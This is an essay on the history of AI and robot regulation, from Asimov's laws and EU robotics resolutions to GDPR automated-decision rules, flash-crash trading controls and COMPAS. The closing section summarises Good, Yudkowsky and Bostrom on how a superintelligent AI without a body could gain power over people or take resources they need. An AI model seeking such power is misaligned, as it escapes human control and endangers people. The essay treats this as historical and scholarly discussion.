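Isaac Asimov set out the Three Laws of Robotics in the 1942 story "Runaround". A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the other two. Asimov later added a law against harming humanity, which ranks above the rest. The laws are written for a machine that can hurt someone, take orders and be destroyed, so they fit a robot much better than a program that turns down loan applications. They also apply to the machine rather than to the people who build it.

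Roboticists who took up ethics in the 2000s were more interested in the people who design, make and use robots than in the robots themselves. The engineer Gianmarco Veruggio coined the word "roboethics" in 2002, and roboticists and philosophers held the first symposium on the subject in Sanremo, Italy, in early 2004. EURON, a European network of robotics researchers, then paid for a workshop in Genoa in 2006. The workshop led to Veruggio's *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (2006), to which more than 50 scientists and technologists contributed. The *Roadmap* dealt with human ethics over about the next ten years and left out robot consciousness and robot rights as premature. It recommended, among other things, a recorder like an aircraft's black box, an identification number for each robot, and a way for operators to limit a robot's autonomy.

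The roadmap mostly assumed that robots have bodies. It sorted ethical problems by type of machine, from humanoids and factory arms to surgical robots and toys. Capurro, in *The Quest for Roboethics*, likewise describes robotics as the making of artificial agents, "mostly as physical devices". But neither text made a body a requirement. One of the roadmap's four views of robots came from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who counted artificial agents in "Cyberspace" among the things that can do good or evil.

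Veruggio wrote that researchers in nuclear physics, bioengineering and computer science had already had to confront the consequences of their work under public pressure, and he wanted roboticists to do the same before anything went badly wrong. A shorter paper from the same year, Veruggio's *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, borrowed a list of concerns from computer ethics: privacy, accuracy, property and access. Ethical work on software therefore preceded work on robots, and roboticists learned from people who had studied databases.

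In September 2010, two British research councils brought together experts from technology, industry, the arts, law and social science to write rules for robotics. The rules appeared online in 2011, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues published them formally in *Principles of Robotics* (2016). They thought nobody could discuss the governance of robots without mentioning Asimov's laws, but that the laws would not work. A robot cannot know all the ways a person might come to harm, or understand every order. More importantly, Asimov's laws treat robots as if they were people, when real laws should apply to the humans who design and use them.

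The group wrote five rules in place of Asimov's. Nobody should design robots mainly as weapons, except for national security. Humans, not robots, are responsible, and should design and run robots to comply with existing law, including privacy law. Robots are products, and should be safe and secure. Because robots are manufactured objects, their makers should not use an illusion of feelings to exploit vulnerable users. People should be able to find out who is responsible for any robot, perhaps from a register like Britain's for cars. Members of the group also agreed to contact journalists who published mistaken stories about robots.

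Bryson (2016) explained in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* that the first three rules corrected Asimov's laws. The academics in the group agreed that the greatest moral hazard was the charisma of robots and people's eagerness to identify with them, because companies and governments could exploit the confusion by presenting a robot as the responsible party. This worry started from machines that people can see and touch, but little in the rules depends on a body. Four of the five rules, all except the ban on weapons, would still make sense if "robot" were changed to "chatbot".

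The rules had some influence. A British standard on the ethical design of robots incorporated them in 2016, and the research agenda attached to the Future of Life Institute's first open letter in 2015 cited them. In a later note, Bryson found UNESCO's recommendation on AI entirely consistent with them and thought the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had replaced the rule on killing with a principle about human wellbeing. But Bryson helped write the British rules, and these similarities alone don't show that the rules influenced either text. In *EPSRC Principles of Robotics* (2017), Michael Szollosy concluded that the rules had failed to create lasting principles for robotics and AI because the group that wrote them had not begun with an adequate understanding of what it means to be human.

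### Whether a body should matter to the law

Robots need laws of their own only if having a body makes a legal difference, and Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued that it does. *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (Calo, 2015) defined a robot as a system that senses the world, processes what it senses and acts on the world. A laptop with a camera does not act on the world, and a remote-controlled car leaves the processing to its driver, so neither is a robot. Calo thought three qualities of robots would create legal problems: they have a physical presence (embodiment), they do useful things that nobody can fully predict (emergence), and people respond to them as if they were alive (social valence).

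Embodiment matters in American law because courts and Congress had shielded the makers of software. If a word processor freezes and destroys a manuscript, the writer has little chance of winning a suit against Microsoft, partly because the economic loss doctrine generally prevents people from suing over purely financial harm caused by a defective product. Congress also protected online platforms from liability for much of what their users post. These protections generally do not apply to physical injuries, such as a broken leg. A robot can run the same unpredictable code as a laptop and can also injure people, so lawyers would have to answer questions about responsibility that they had been able to avoid with software.

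In Brookings' *The case for a federal robotics commission* (2014), Calo had already proposed a small body of engineers and lawyers to deal with this. It would advise agencies, courts and legislators but would not make or enforce rules. When Toyota drivers reported that their cars had accelerated by themselves, the US road safety agency lacked the expertise to examine the software and had to ask NASA. Despite its name, the commission would have dealt with a good deal of software. Two of Calo's five main examples were stock-trading algorithms and radios that choose their own frequency. Congress never created the commission, so the United States lost a possible source of expertise on software.

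In an example from the same proposal, a visible machine, the drone, drew attention to surveillance but also narrowed the rules that followed. In 2010 Calo predicted that drones would start a national debate about privacy, since people can picture a metal object watching them from the sky more easily than they can picture online data collection. Legislators reacted strongly, but their laws almost always covered only unmanned aircraft and left out robots that climb buildings and cameras strapped to birds.

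The science fiction writer Cory Doctorow objected that any legal principle that suited robots also seemed useful for computers. Calo answered that robots act on the world directly, but added that the government would need the expertise even if robots were only computers.

Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, raised a more basic objection in *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015). He argued that a technology has no essential qualities from which lawyers can derive its rules, because what matters about it depends on how people use it. Thirty years earlier, a lawyer might have thought the essence of a mobile phone was making calls away from home. Computers have always had bodies, and a dropped laptop can break a toe. A robot is different because of its programming, which it shares with software. Balkin also pointed out that several of Calo's examples, such as high-speed trading, threaten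 no physical injury but could still be catastrophic.

Balkin expected the boundary between robots and AI agents to blur, and saw two problems common to both. Lawmakers must decide which humans should answer for what a machine does when many people have worked on its code and nobody foresaw the result. They must also deal with people's habit of treating machines as human for some purposes and as objects for others. Balkin used *Her*, a 2013 film about a man who falls in love with an operating system, to illustrate that people can treat a machine as human even if it has no body. A program that talks may seem more human than a machine that moves, because people have long associated speech with humanity.

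Calo and Balkin disagreed less than their titles suggest. Calo placed robots on a continuum and was willing to include a projected human figure that talks to visitors and orders takeaway food. Ignacio Cofone's *Servers and Waiters* (2018) later used Calo's three qualities to place robots and AI agents between tools and people, which makes embodiment a matter of degree. But Balkin's account better explains why the physical robot seemed so urgent to lawyers. Judges and legislators had limited liability for software, mostly in the 1990s, to help a young industry. That choice, rather than a preoccupation with robots, had left many people without compensation for harm from software.

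Balkin ended by warning lawyers not to mistake a vivid imagination for knowledge. He argued that fiction, from Pygmalion's statue to *The Terminator*, had made them feel that they knew what the law of robotics would be about.

### The European Parliament asks for a law on robots

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) opens with Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and Karel Čapek's robots. It then states that Asimov's laws must apply to designers, producers and operators, since nobody can convert them into machine code. Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, led the work for the legal affairs committee and presented a first version, the European Parliament's *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016), in May 2016. Parliament adopted the final text on 16 February 2017 by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions.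 The resolution asked the Commission to propose a directive but did not itself make law, because only the Commission can formally propose most EU legislation.

Besides stories, there were economic reasons for choosing robots. The resolution notes that robot sales grew by an average of 17% a year between 2010 and 2014, and by 29% in 2014 alone. It describes the car industry as most in need of common rules and has separate passages on vehicles, drones, care robots and medical robots. Companies were already selling or testing these machines, and differing national laws could have divided the European market.

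Parliament wanted a common definition of a smart robot that took account of five characteristics:

- it gains autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data with its environment;
- it learns from experience and interaction, although this is optional;
- it has "at least a minor physical support";
- it adapts its behaviour to its environment;
- it is not alive in the biological sense.

The third characteristic would exclude most software. The annex to the resolution refers to "the form of the robot's physical support", which suggests that Parliament meant the robot's own body and not a remote server. Software would therefore probably not qualify just because every program runs on a physical computer, as Balkin had observed.

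The resolution nevertheless contains quite a lot about software. It warns that machine learning makes it harder to ensure non-discrimination, due process and transparency. It calls for human control and verification in automated decisions by businesses, courts and public authorities, and raises the possibility that AI will one day surpass human intelligence. It notes that traditional contract law does not suit machines that choose a business partner, negotiate terms and conclude a deal, which a program can do without a body. It also states that people must always be able to learn the reasons for any AI-assisted decision that substantially affects someone's life.

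The resolution largely drops software when it turns to remedies. All six of its options for dealing with liability, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a public register, refer to robots. The annex adds that whatever solution the Commission chose for "robots" and "artificial intelligence" should not limit the compensation available to victims. Members of Parliament had evidently not overlooked software, but they had worked out their legal proposals for machines that could physically injure people.

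### Electronic persons

The last of the six options attracted far more attention than the others. Under it, the Commission would consider creating, in the long run, a legal status for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots. These robots would become "electronic persons" responsible for compensating for any damage they cause. A company is roughly comparable, since it can own money, sign contracts and lose a lawsuit without being human. If nobody could trace an accident to a particular programmer, owner or manufacturer, the victim could claim against the robot, and presumably an insurance policy or fund would pay.

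The resolution gives reason to doubt that Parliament was committed to this. It states that for the time being "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot". Its code of conduct for engineers also places responsibility on humans, as the British group did in 2010. According to Kalogeraki's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), Delvaux said in the debate before the vote that robots are not human beings and that nobody wanted to treat them as such.

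Many experts opposed the idea anyway. Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, wrote an open letter to the Commission in March 2018. In SIDO Lyon's *AI and Robotics*, a call for signatures, she described the letter as modelled on Elon Musk's, presumably one of the letters against autonomous weapons that he had signed. More than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics signed hers. They called the new status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" (Euronews, 2018).

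Part of their complaint was about the robot image. One of the signatories wrote on the RENFORCE Blog (2018) that the letter objected to Parliament's reliance on science fiction. The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* quotes the letter's charge that the resolution rested on "a superficial understanding" of how unpredictable robots are and how far they can teach themselves.

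The letter also made the legal argument that neither existing kind of legal person would solve the problem, as Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019) recounts. If robots had the status of natural persons, they would acquire human rights, which could conflict with the rights of actual humans. If they had the status of companies, they would need people to represent and direct them, and those people might as well be liable themselves. Noel Sharkey, who had been warning about armed robots since 2007, suspected that manufacturers wanted to escape responsibility for their machines, although industry leaders were among those who signed the letter.

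The experts were right that the resolution exaggerated what robots could do. But its idea of electronic persons responded to a real problem in liability law and cannot be fully explained by science fiction. A victim may be unable to show whose mistake caused the harm, and this can also happen when software without a body does something nobody foresaw. The robot image may have made electronic persons seem a natural solution, though an unusual one, since it is easier to imagine suing a humanoid machine than a piece of software.

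The Commission left the idea of giving autonomous systems legal personality out of its AI strategy in April 2018. In November 2019 a group of liability experts advising the Commission found it unnecessary, and in October 2020 Parliament came to the same view in a new resolution on liability.

### How "robotics" became "AI"

The shift from robots to AI began before the experts published their letter. In October 2017 EU heads of government asked the Commission for a European approach to AI by early 2018, listing AI with blockchain as an emerging trend. On 9 March 2018 the European Commission (2018) invited applications for an expert group on AI, which was to draft ethical guidelines by the end of the year. The announcement mentioned better healthcare, safer transport and more sustainable farming. That month Nevejans still expected a strategy on "AI and Robotics", but the document the Commission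 sent to national governments on 26 April was titled *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*.

The table follows the subject from Parliament's resolution to the draft law.

| Date | Document | Main subject | Place of the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | Parliament's resolution on civil law rules | Robotics, with AI alongside | A smart robot has at least a minor physical support |
| April 2018 | Commission's strategy | AI | AI may be purely software or part of a device |
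| April 2019 | Expert group's definition | AI | AI systems are software "and possibly also hardware" |
| February 2020 | Commission's White Paper | AI | Product safety law may not cover software sold on its own |
| October 2020 | Parliament's resolution on liability | AI | The rules should cover physical and virtual activities |
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal for the AI Act | AI | An AI system is software |

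In 2017 Parliament had treated "bots" and machine learning as additions to a text on robots. Two years later, the expert group's definition instead listed robotics as one branch of AI, next to machine learning and automated reasoning. The group also published the ethical guidelines, which called for human oversight, transparency and fairness, among other things.

The 2020 White Paper came closest to acknowledging that the law had favoured physical machines over software. EU safety rules covered software built into a product, such as the software in a car. Outside a few sectors with explicit rules, such as medical devices, the Commission considered it an open question whether these rules covered software sold on its own.

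The proposal for the AI Act defined an AI system as "software" that used one of a list of techniques to produce content, predictions, recommendations or decisions for purposes set by humans. The draft banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and applied most of its duties only to uses it classed as high-risk. Some of these uses involved safety components of machines, lifts and toys. Many others did not require a moving machine, including programs that sort job applications, mark exams, assess asylum claims or decide who gets a loan.

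The draft still used robots as an example in an introductory passage, which states that increasingly autonomous robots in factories and care should be able to operate safely in complex environments. It excluded AI developed or used only for military purposes, so it did not cover killer robots. It required that people be able to oversee high-risk systems. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models; legislators added these later.

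### Whether robots opened the way or held things up

The duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine is the best evidence that robot ethics helped. The British group wanted robots to make clear that they were machines. Parliament's 2017 resolution would have had designers ensure that robots are identifiable as robots when they interact with humans. The 2019 guidelines gave people the right to know when they are interacting with an AI system, and the draft AI Act made telling them a legal duty unless it was obvious. A rule that roboticists had devised partly for toys and companions would thus cover chatbots. However, lawmakers could evidently reach the same rule without starting from robots, since California passed a law in 2018 that required online bots to identify themselves when they try to sell something or influence a vote.

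According to the RENFORCE account, the Commission drafted its 2018 strategy in response to Parliament's 2017 resolution. Parliament's October 2020 resolutions on AI ethics and liability also cite the 2017 resolution, and the Commission cited the 2020 resolutions when it proposed the AI Act. This shows that officials knew the earlier work and regarded the files as related. It is much weaker evidence that they would have done less, or acted later, if Parliament had never studied robots, because the heads of government had separately asked for an AI policy.

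The resolution's passages on automated decisions seem the most likely source for a law on software, but their subject was not new in 2017. The EU data-protection law that Parliament approved in April 2016 already covered some decisions made entirely by computer. Delvaux's draft report came less than seven weeks after that vote. Parliament's work on robots therefore did not stop it from passing a major law on software and data, and did not introduce members to the subject of automated decisions.

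The dates give little support to the claim that attention to robots wasted much time. Parliament spent about two years on its resolution, and the Commission published its strategy on AI only 14 months after the vote. The proposal for the AI Act took another three years, during which officials appointed experts, wrote and tested guidelines, waited for a new Commission to take office in 2019, and consulted the public on the White Paper, receiving more than 1,200 responses. All of this work was about AI, and disputes over robots had little part in it. Electronic personality did take up public debate in the spring of 2018, but it was one of six options, and the Commission dropped it without much difficulty.

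Other events explain the shift from robots to AI better than any lesson from the earlier policy work on robots. By 2017 machine learning had improved enough for companies to use it in search, translation, advertising and medical imaging, and China had announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. European governments feared falling behind. In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen promised legislation on the human and ethical implications of AI within her first 100 days as Commission president. The promise led to the White Paper rather than a law, but it committed the Commission to legislate. These events could have shifted attention to AI even if policymakers had not lost interest in robots.

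The case that lawmaking was delayed is strongest for liability. Parliament had asked for a directive on robots that would cover it, but the Commission never proposed one. The draft AI Act had no rules on compensation for victims. It was 2024 before the EU revised its product liability directive so that software expressly counts as a product, whether or not it comes inside a device.

Yet a quick response to Parliament might have left people harmed by software no better off. A directive built on the 2017 definition would have covered a delivery robot that knocked down a pedestrian, but probably not a server-based medical program that recommended the wrong dose. Once such a definition was in force, the Commission would have had to persuade governments and Parliament to amend it. Liability law had also favoured physical products long before Parliament took up robots. The original directive, from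 1985, defined products as movable goods and electricity, and lawyers argued for decades about whether software counted.

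## Rules for automated decisions that were made without the robot image

Governments have addressed software without the robot image, contrary to the strongest charge against that image, which is that it led them to overlook software altogether. France restricted automated decisions about people in 1978, six years before *The Terminator* and 39 years before the European Parliament asked for a law on robots. Financial regulators wrote detailed rules for trading programs after a market crash in 2010, and American legislators took up biased algorithms after a dispute over a criminal risk score in 2016. Robots had little to do with these cases, so they show what governments did about software when they had other dangers in mind.

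### France's rule against deciding by profile

In March 1974 *Le Monde* revealed that the French government planned to give every citizen a single number and use it to link different departments' files. The project was called SAFARI, and the newspaper's headline described it as a hunt for the French. The outcry led to a law on computing, files and liberties, dated 6 January 1978. The public vividly pictured the danger as a state that knew too much, rather than as a robot.

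The law's final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), limits automated decisions in its second article. In the English translation quoted by Bygrave (2000) in *Minding the machine*, an official or private decision that involves judging how someone behaves cannot rest "solely on any automatic processing of data" that gives a profile of the person. The rule for courts omits "solely", which suggests that a judge may not base a ruling even partly on such a profile. The third article lets people learn and dispute the data and reasoning behind any automated result used against them.

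Parliament created a commission, the CNIL, to enforce the law. Public bodies generally needed its opinion before processing personal data, while companies had to file a declaration. The CNIL's *2eme rapport d'activité* (1982) records nearly 17,000 declarations in a year, most of them filed on a simplified form for routine systems. It also describes GAMIN, a health ministry system that was an early test of the rule on profiles.

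GAMIN had been running since 1973 in areas with about 60% of France's young children. Doctors filled in health certificates when a child was eight days, nine months and two years old. The program applied about 170 medical and social risk factors and printed a notice for each child who seemed to need priority attention. In June 1981 the commission rejected this use of the system. It objected that the program mixed facts with doctors' impressions, and that many practitioners doubted the risk model. It let the ministry keep using the data for anonymous statistics.

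But the commission did not find a breach of the article on automated decisions. A doctor still decided what to do about each child, and the printed notice was only one element in that decision. The commission had to rely on the law's more general protection of human rights and privacy, and on the right to dispute a program's reasoning.

The weapons talks in Geneva make much the same exception for targeting software when a person approves each target. France had made that distinction in a law about files 35 years before states agreed to hold the talks, so lawyers can evidently make it without the image of a robot.

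### Europe adopts the rule

Few countries copied France at first. Bygrave, a specialist in data-protection law, lists only Portugal in 1991 and Spain in 1992. In 1995 the EU's Data Protection Directive extended the idea to every member state. Article 15 gave people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing of data intended to evaluate certain personal aspects", such as creditworthiness or performance at work. The right applied only if the decision had legal effects or significantly affected the person.

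The European Commission gave two reasons for the rule while it was drafting the directive. The first was that people judged only by their "data shadow" would lose the chance to influence decisions about them. The second was that a computer's answer looks so objective that an official may give it too much weight, a tendency that experts on military targeting now call automation bias. The Commission thought an employer should not reject a job applicant solely because of a computerised psychological test. A bank could approve a loan automatically, but a person should review an application before the bank refused it.

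Bygrave admired the principle but doubted it would have much effect. Article 15 of the directive applied only if there was a decision, it had significant effects, no person had any real influence on it, and it evaluated someone's character or behaviour. The right disappeared if any one of these conditions was not met, so Bygrave compared it to a house of cards. There were also exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law. In 2000 fully automated decisions of this kind still seemed far from widespread, so the directive was in some ways ahead of the software it regulated.

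The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, replaced the directive. Its Article 22 covers any decision "based solely on automated processing, including profiling, which produces legal effects" or affects someone in a similarly significant way. On Bygrave's reading, the decision no longer has to involve a profile. The article makes exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law, and explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let people put their case, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Other articles require organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" and allow fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover for breaches.

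Mendoza and Bygrave (2017), in *The Right Not to Be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, judged the new article stronger on paper but again doubted its practical effect. Future of Privacy Forum's *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (2022) drew on more than 70 cases from 18 European countries, the UK and the EU's data-protection supervisor. The cases dealt with credit scores, recruitment, social assistance and the management of platform workers in Italy and the Netherlands. Only 19 were court rulings, and some of the rest were opinions or general guidance. The collection is incomplete, but it covers years before and after the GDPR took effect. This early record is modest given that millions of people apply for loans and jobs each year.

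Courts have since made the article harder to avoid. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the score to banks. SCHUFA could say that it made no decision, while the bank could say that an employee had made one. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the score is itself an automated decision, prohibited in principle, if banks give it "a determining role" in granting credit (CJEU, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, 2023). In February 2025 the court added that people are entitled to an explanation of how a program reached its result, and that a company cannot simply refuse by calling its method a trade secret.

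The meaning of "solely" is still disputed. A group of French associations, including the social workers' association ANAS, has asked the country's highest administrative court to end a risk score that the family benefits agency gives every claimant. The agency uses the scores to choose whom to inspect, and the associations argue that this breaches Article 22. The pleading gives only one side of the case, but it raises much the same question as GAMIN did more than 40 years earlier, about how far a program may select people before it has in effect decided something about them.

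### The flash crash and the power to stop a program

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), traced the fall to a single large sale, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). An investment firm, widely reported to be Waddell & Reed, wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts that tracked the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

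The firm left the sale to a program that, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, placed orders at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier one of similar size had taken more than five hours.

The buyers included high-frequency traders, firms that use programs to buy and sell within fractions of a second and try never to hold much. Once they had bought more than they wanted, they sold, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Regulators called this "hot potato" trading. The high volume reflected very little real demand, but the selling program could not detect that.

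As a simplified example, suppose other business accounts for 10,000 contracts a minute. If each contract the program sells changes hands once, total volume settles at about 11,000 and the program sells about 990 a minute. If each changes hands five times in the following minute, volume settles at about 18,200 and the program sells about 1,640 a minute, two-thirds more, even though there are no new buyers.

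An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. In the market for individual shares, many firms' systems had shut themselves down. With so few genuine offers left, some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000.

*The Flash Crash*, a study that used detailed records of the futures trades, found that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash and had traded much as they did on the three days before. Each program could follow its instructions while the market as a whole failed. But financial professionals readily blamed software, even though it had no physical body. The study cites a survey from June 2010 in which more than 80% of US retail financial advisers blamed "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading", and the WatersTechnology column *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun* called the selling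 program "the face of evil behind the crash".

In June 2010, within weeks of the crash, the SEC approved pauses in trading for individual shares whose price moved by 10% in five minutes. It later replaced these pauses with price bands outside which a share cannot trade. In November it required brokers to check every order automatically against limits on size, price and credit before the order reached an exchange. It had proposed this rule in January, four months before the crash. Pauses for the whole market were introduced after the 1987 crash, which many people had blamed partly on computerised selling.

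The EU regulates algorithmic trading through MiFID II, a law on financial markets that it adopted in 2014 and applied from January 2018. The law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer determines details of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. Firms must test their programs before using them, set limits on orders and monitor trading as it happens. They also need a "kill functionality" that lets them cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Exchanges must be able to halt trading and must give firms somewhere to test their programs. Campaigners against autonomous weapons made a similar demand, that people stay in control of machines, but financial regulators had failures in their own field to learn from.

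These controls do not always work. In August 2012 faulty software at the American firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The SEC fined Knight for breaking the new rule on checks. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked more than half of it, but a program sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. The industry also resisted some proposals, including rules the CFTC proposed in 2015 that would have given it access to trading firms' source code. The CFTC abandoned them in 2020 in favour of general principles.

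### COMPAS and the laws that followed

The United States had nothing like Article 15. Bygrave pointed out at the time that the terms it agreed with the EU in 2000 for transferring personal data left out the article's principle. Meanwhile, American courts were starting to use software that estimated how likely a defendant was to commit another crime. One such program, COMPAS, dates from 1998.

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with the later records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had been given a medium or high score. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that its scores were fair because black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend.

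Statisticians soon showed that both could be right. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 people in one group will reoffend, and 300 of the 1,000 in another. A program flags 60% of the future reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. In the first group it flags 500 people, 200 of them wrongly, which is 40% of the people who will not reoffend. In the second it flags 300 people, 120 of them wrongly, which is 17% of the people who will not reoffend. When the groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally cannot satisfy both ideas of fairness, so legislators who ban bias have to say which kind they mean.

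Two months after ProPublica's article, Wisconsin's supreme court ruled on an appeal by Eric Loomis, whose judge had referred to a COMPAS score at sentencing. The court said judges could consider the scores if they came with written warnings about their limits, but could not treat them as decisive. France's 1978 law had placed stricter limits on courts.

New York City set up a task force on automated decisions in 2018. In 2021 it passed a law that requires employers to have certain hiring programs audited each year for bias by race and sex. Enforcement began in 2023, but when Lucas Wright and other researchers checked 391 employers, only 18 had published an audit. The law covers a program only if it replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does.

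Members of Congress first introduced an Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2019 and have reintroduced it several times, but it has not passed. Colorado went further than other states in 2024 with a law requiring those who develop or use AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and several other areas. Legislators postponed the law in August 2025, before any of it had taken effect. The same year, California's privacy agency completed regulations that require businesses, from January 2027, to tell people about some automated decisions and often to let them opt out.

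Britain has loosened the rule it inherited from the EU. A 2025 act replaced Article 22 with provisions that allow fully automated decisions in more cases, as long as people can contest them and ask for a human to intervene. According to Inside Privacy's *Automated Decision-Making*, on 31 March 2026 the British regulator began consulting on how to interpret the new provisions and published a report on automated recruitment.

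American legislators were slower than Europe's to deal with programs like COMPAS because the two started from different laws. Europe had regulators for personal data in general, while the United States protected data in particular areas such as credit and health. The robot image is a poor explanation for the delay, since European audiences had watched the same films and Europe had a rule on automated decisions two decades before the dispute over COMPAS.

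### What made these programs possible to regulate

The programs differed greatly, but each rule gave a regulator a fairly clear idea of where to look, what to prevent and whom to hold responsible.

| Rule | Where it applies | Main harm | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decisions about a person | Unfair treatment that nobody has considered | The organisation that decides, or the maker of a decisive score |
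| US trading checks and MiFID II | Financial markets | Faulty or excessive orders | Brokers, trading firms and exchanges |
| New York City's hiring law | Hiring and promotion | Discrimination by race or sex | Employers and employment agencies |

Article 22 fits the pattern least well because it applies in almost every sector, but it makes up for this by defining a type of decision. Its history suggests that this approach has a drawback, because such a broad rule needs a set of conditions to keep it within bounds, which Bygrave likens to a house of cards. The trading rules are narrower and far more practical, since a supervisor can ask a firm for its test results or check whether the firm can cancel its orders.

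One general-purpose system, such as a large language model, might draft a rejection letter, write a trading program and help someone break into a network. Existing rules still apply when a firm uses it in a field they cover. A bank that lets a chatbot refuse loans has duties under Article 22 of the GDPR, and a firm that lets a chatbot place orders must test it under MiFID II. But these rules place few duties on a developer before anyone has chosen a use for the system. They also don't cover harm that involves neither a decision about a particular person nor an order on a market.

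### Robots or timing

The simplest explanation for this gap is that legislators could hardly have written detailed duties for the developers of such systems before the systems existed. The EU adopted MiFID II in 2014 and the GDPR in 2016. OpenAI released GPT-3, an early language model that could handle many tasks, in 2020, and ChatGPT in November 2022.

Legislators also struggled with existing software. Bygrave argued in *Machine Learning, Cognitive Sovereignty and Data Protection Rights* that machine learning was not prominent in the negotiations over the GDPR. Legislators may not have appreciated, for example, that an organisation might have to explain a program whose reasoning it did not understand. Bygrave called the rules on automated decisions, taken alone, "overly narrow and ambiguous".

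Data-protection and financial regulators had thought about software for decades, and robots hardly came up in their fields, but they did not write rules for general-purpose software either. If the robot image had kept governments from preparing for such software, these regulators should have been better prepared, so their record counts against that explanation. The comparison is imperfect because they had limited mandates and would probably have left a broader subject to someone else. Robots may still have distracted the ministers or legislators who could have taken it up.

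A few lawyers thought ahead. In a footnote in 2000, Bygrave considered software agents so independent that it would be hard to connect their behaviour with any particular human, and concluded that someone could probably still be held legally responsible. Data-protection regulators in France, Britain, Spain and Singapore have only recently begun to publish their views on such agents, a quarter of a century later. Until the agents existed, regulators had no firms to inspect and no complaints from people the agents had harmed.

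Timing is a weaker excuse from 2020 onwards. The European Commission proposed the AI Act ten months after GPT-3 appeared, but its draft still classified AI by use, much as earlier laws had, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Classifying by use had worked tolerably well for single-purpose programs, and it probably explains the omission better than the robot image does.

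## The argument that dangerous AI needs no body

Legislators had no general-purpose AI to regulate before 2020, but a few writers had warned about it since the 1950s. They thought a machine could be dangerous because of what it could work out, even without a robot's body. Their argument helps test whether the robot image drew officials' attention away from software. If officials never came across the argument, films about robots may have hidden it from them. If they knew it and still waited, they may have found it silly or just thought it was too early to act.

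### From Good to Russell

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its first clear form. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, and it might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so each machine could design a better successor. Good also wrote about "embodiment", but he meant the physical form in which a brain or a computer holds memory and meaning, which a server also has.

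Gizmodo includes two parts of the 1965 passage that people often leave out when they quote it. Good believed that human survival depended on building the machine, and thought people could rely on it only if it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. He added that hardly anyone made this point outside science fiction, and that science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously. He later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL kills astronauts by operating their ship's equipment.

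Good said little about how a thinking machine would gain power over people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took up that question in a chapter (Yudkowsky 2006) for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book published in 2008. He thought the word "intelligence" misled people because it made them think of a professor, who is less powerful than someone with a gun or a fortune. He argued that guns and money are themselves products of human intelligence, which is why mice have neither. Persuasion and leadership are also mental skills, so a machine that surpassed people at thinking might surpass them at these too.

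*Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, 2014) reports a similar complaint from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that people imagine superintelligent machines as unusually clever maths nerds. If so, someone can picture software instead of a robot and still underestimate it, by imagining a program that can do sums but can't persuade people.

Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, dismissed the "robot rebellion" as science fiction. They expected a superintelligent system to be indifferent to people rather than resentful, and thought it might take the energy people need to live because it had another use for it. But they imagined it doing so with "pervasive data networks and autonomous robotics". The argument is that a dangerous AI need not have a robot to begin with, not that robots are harmless.

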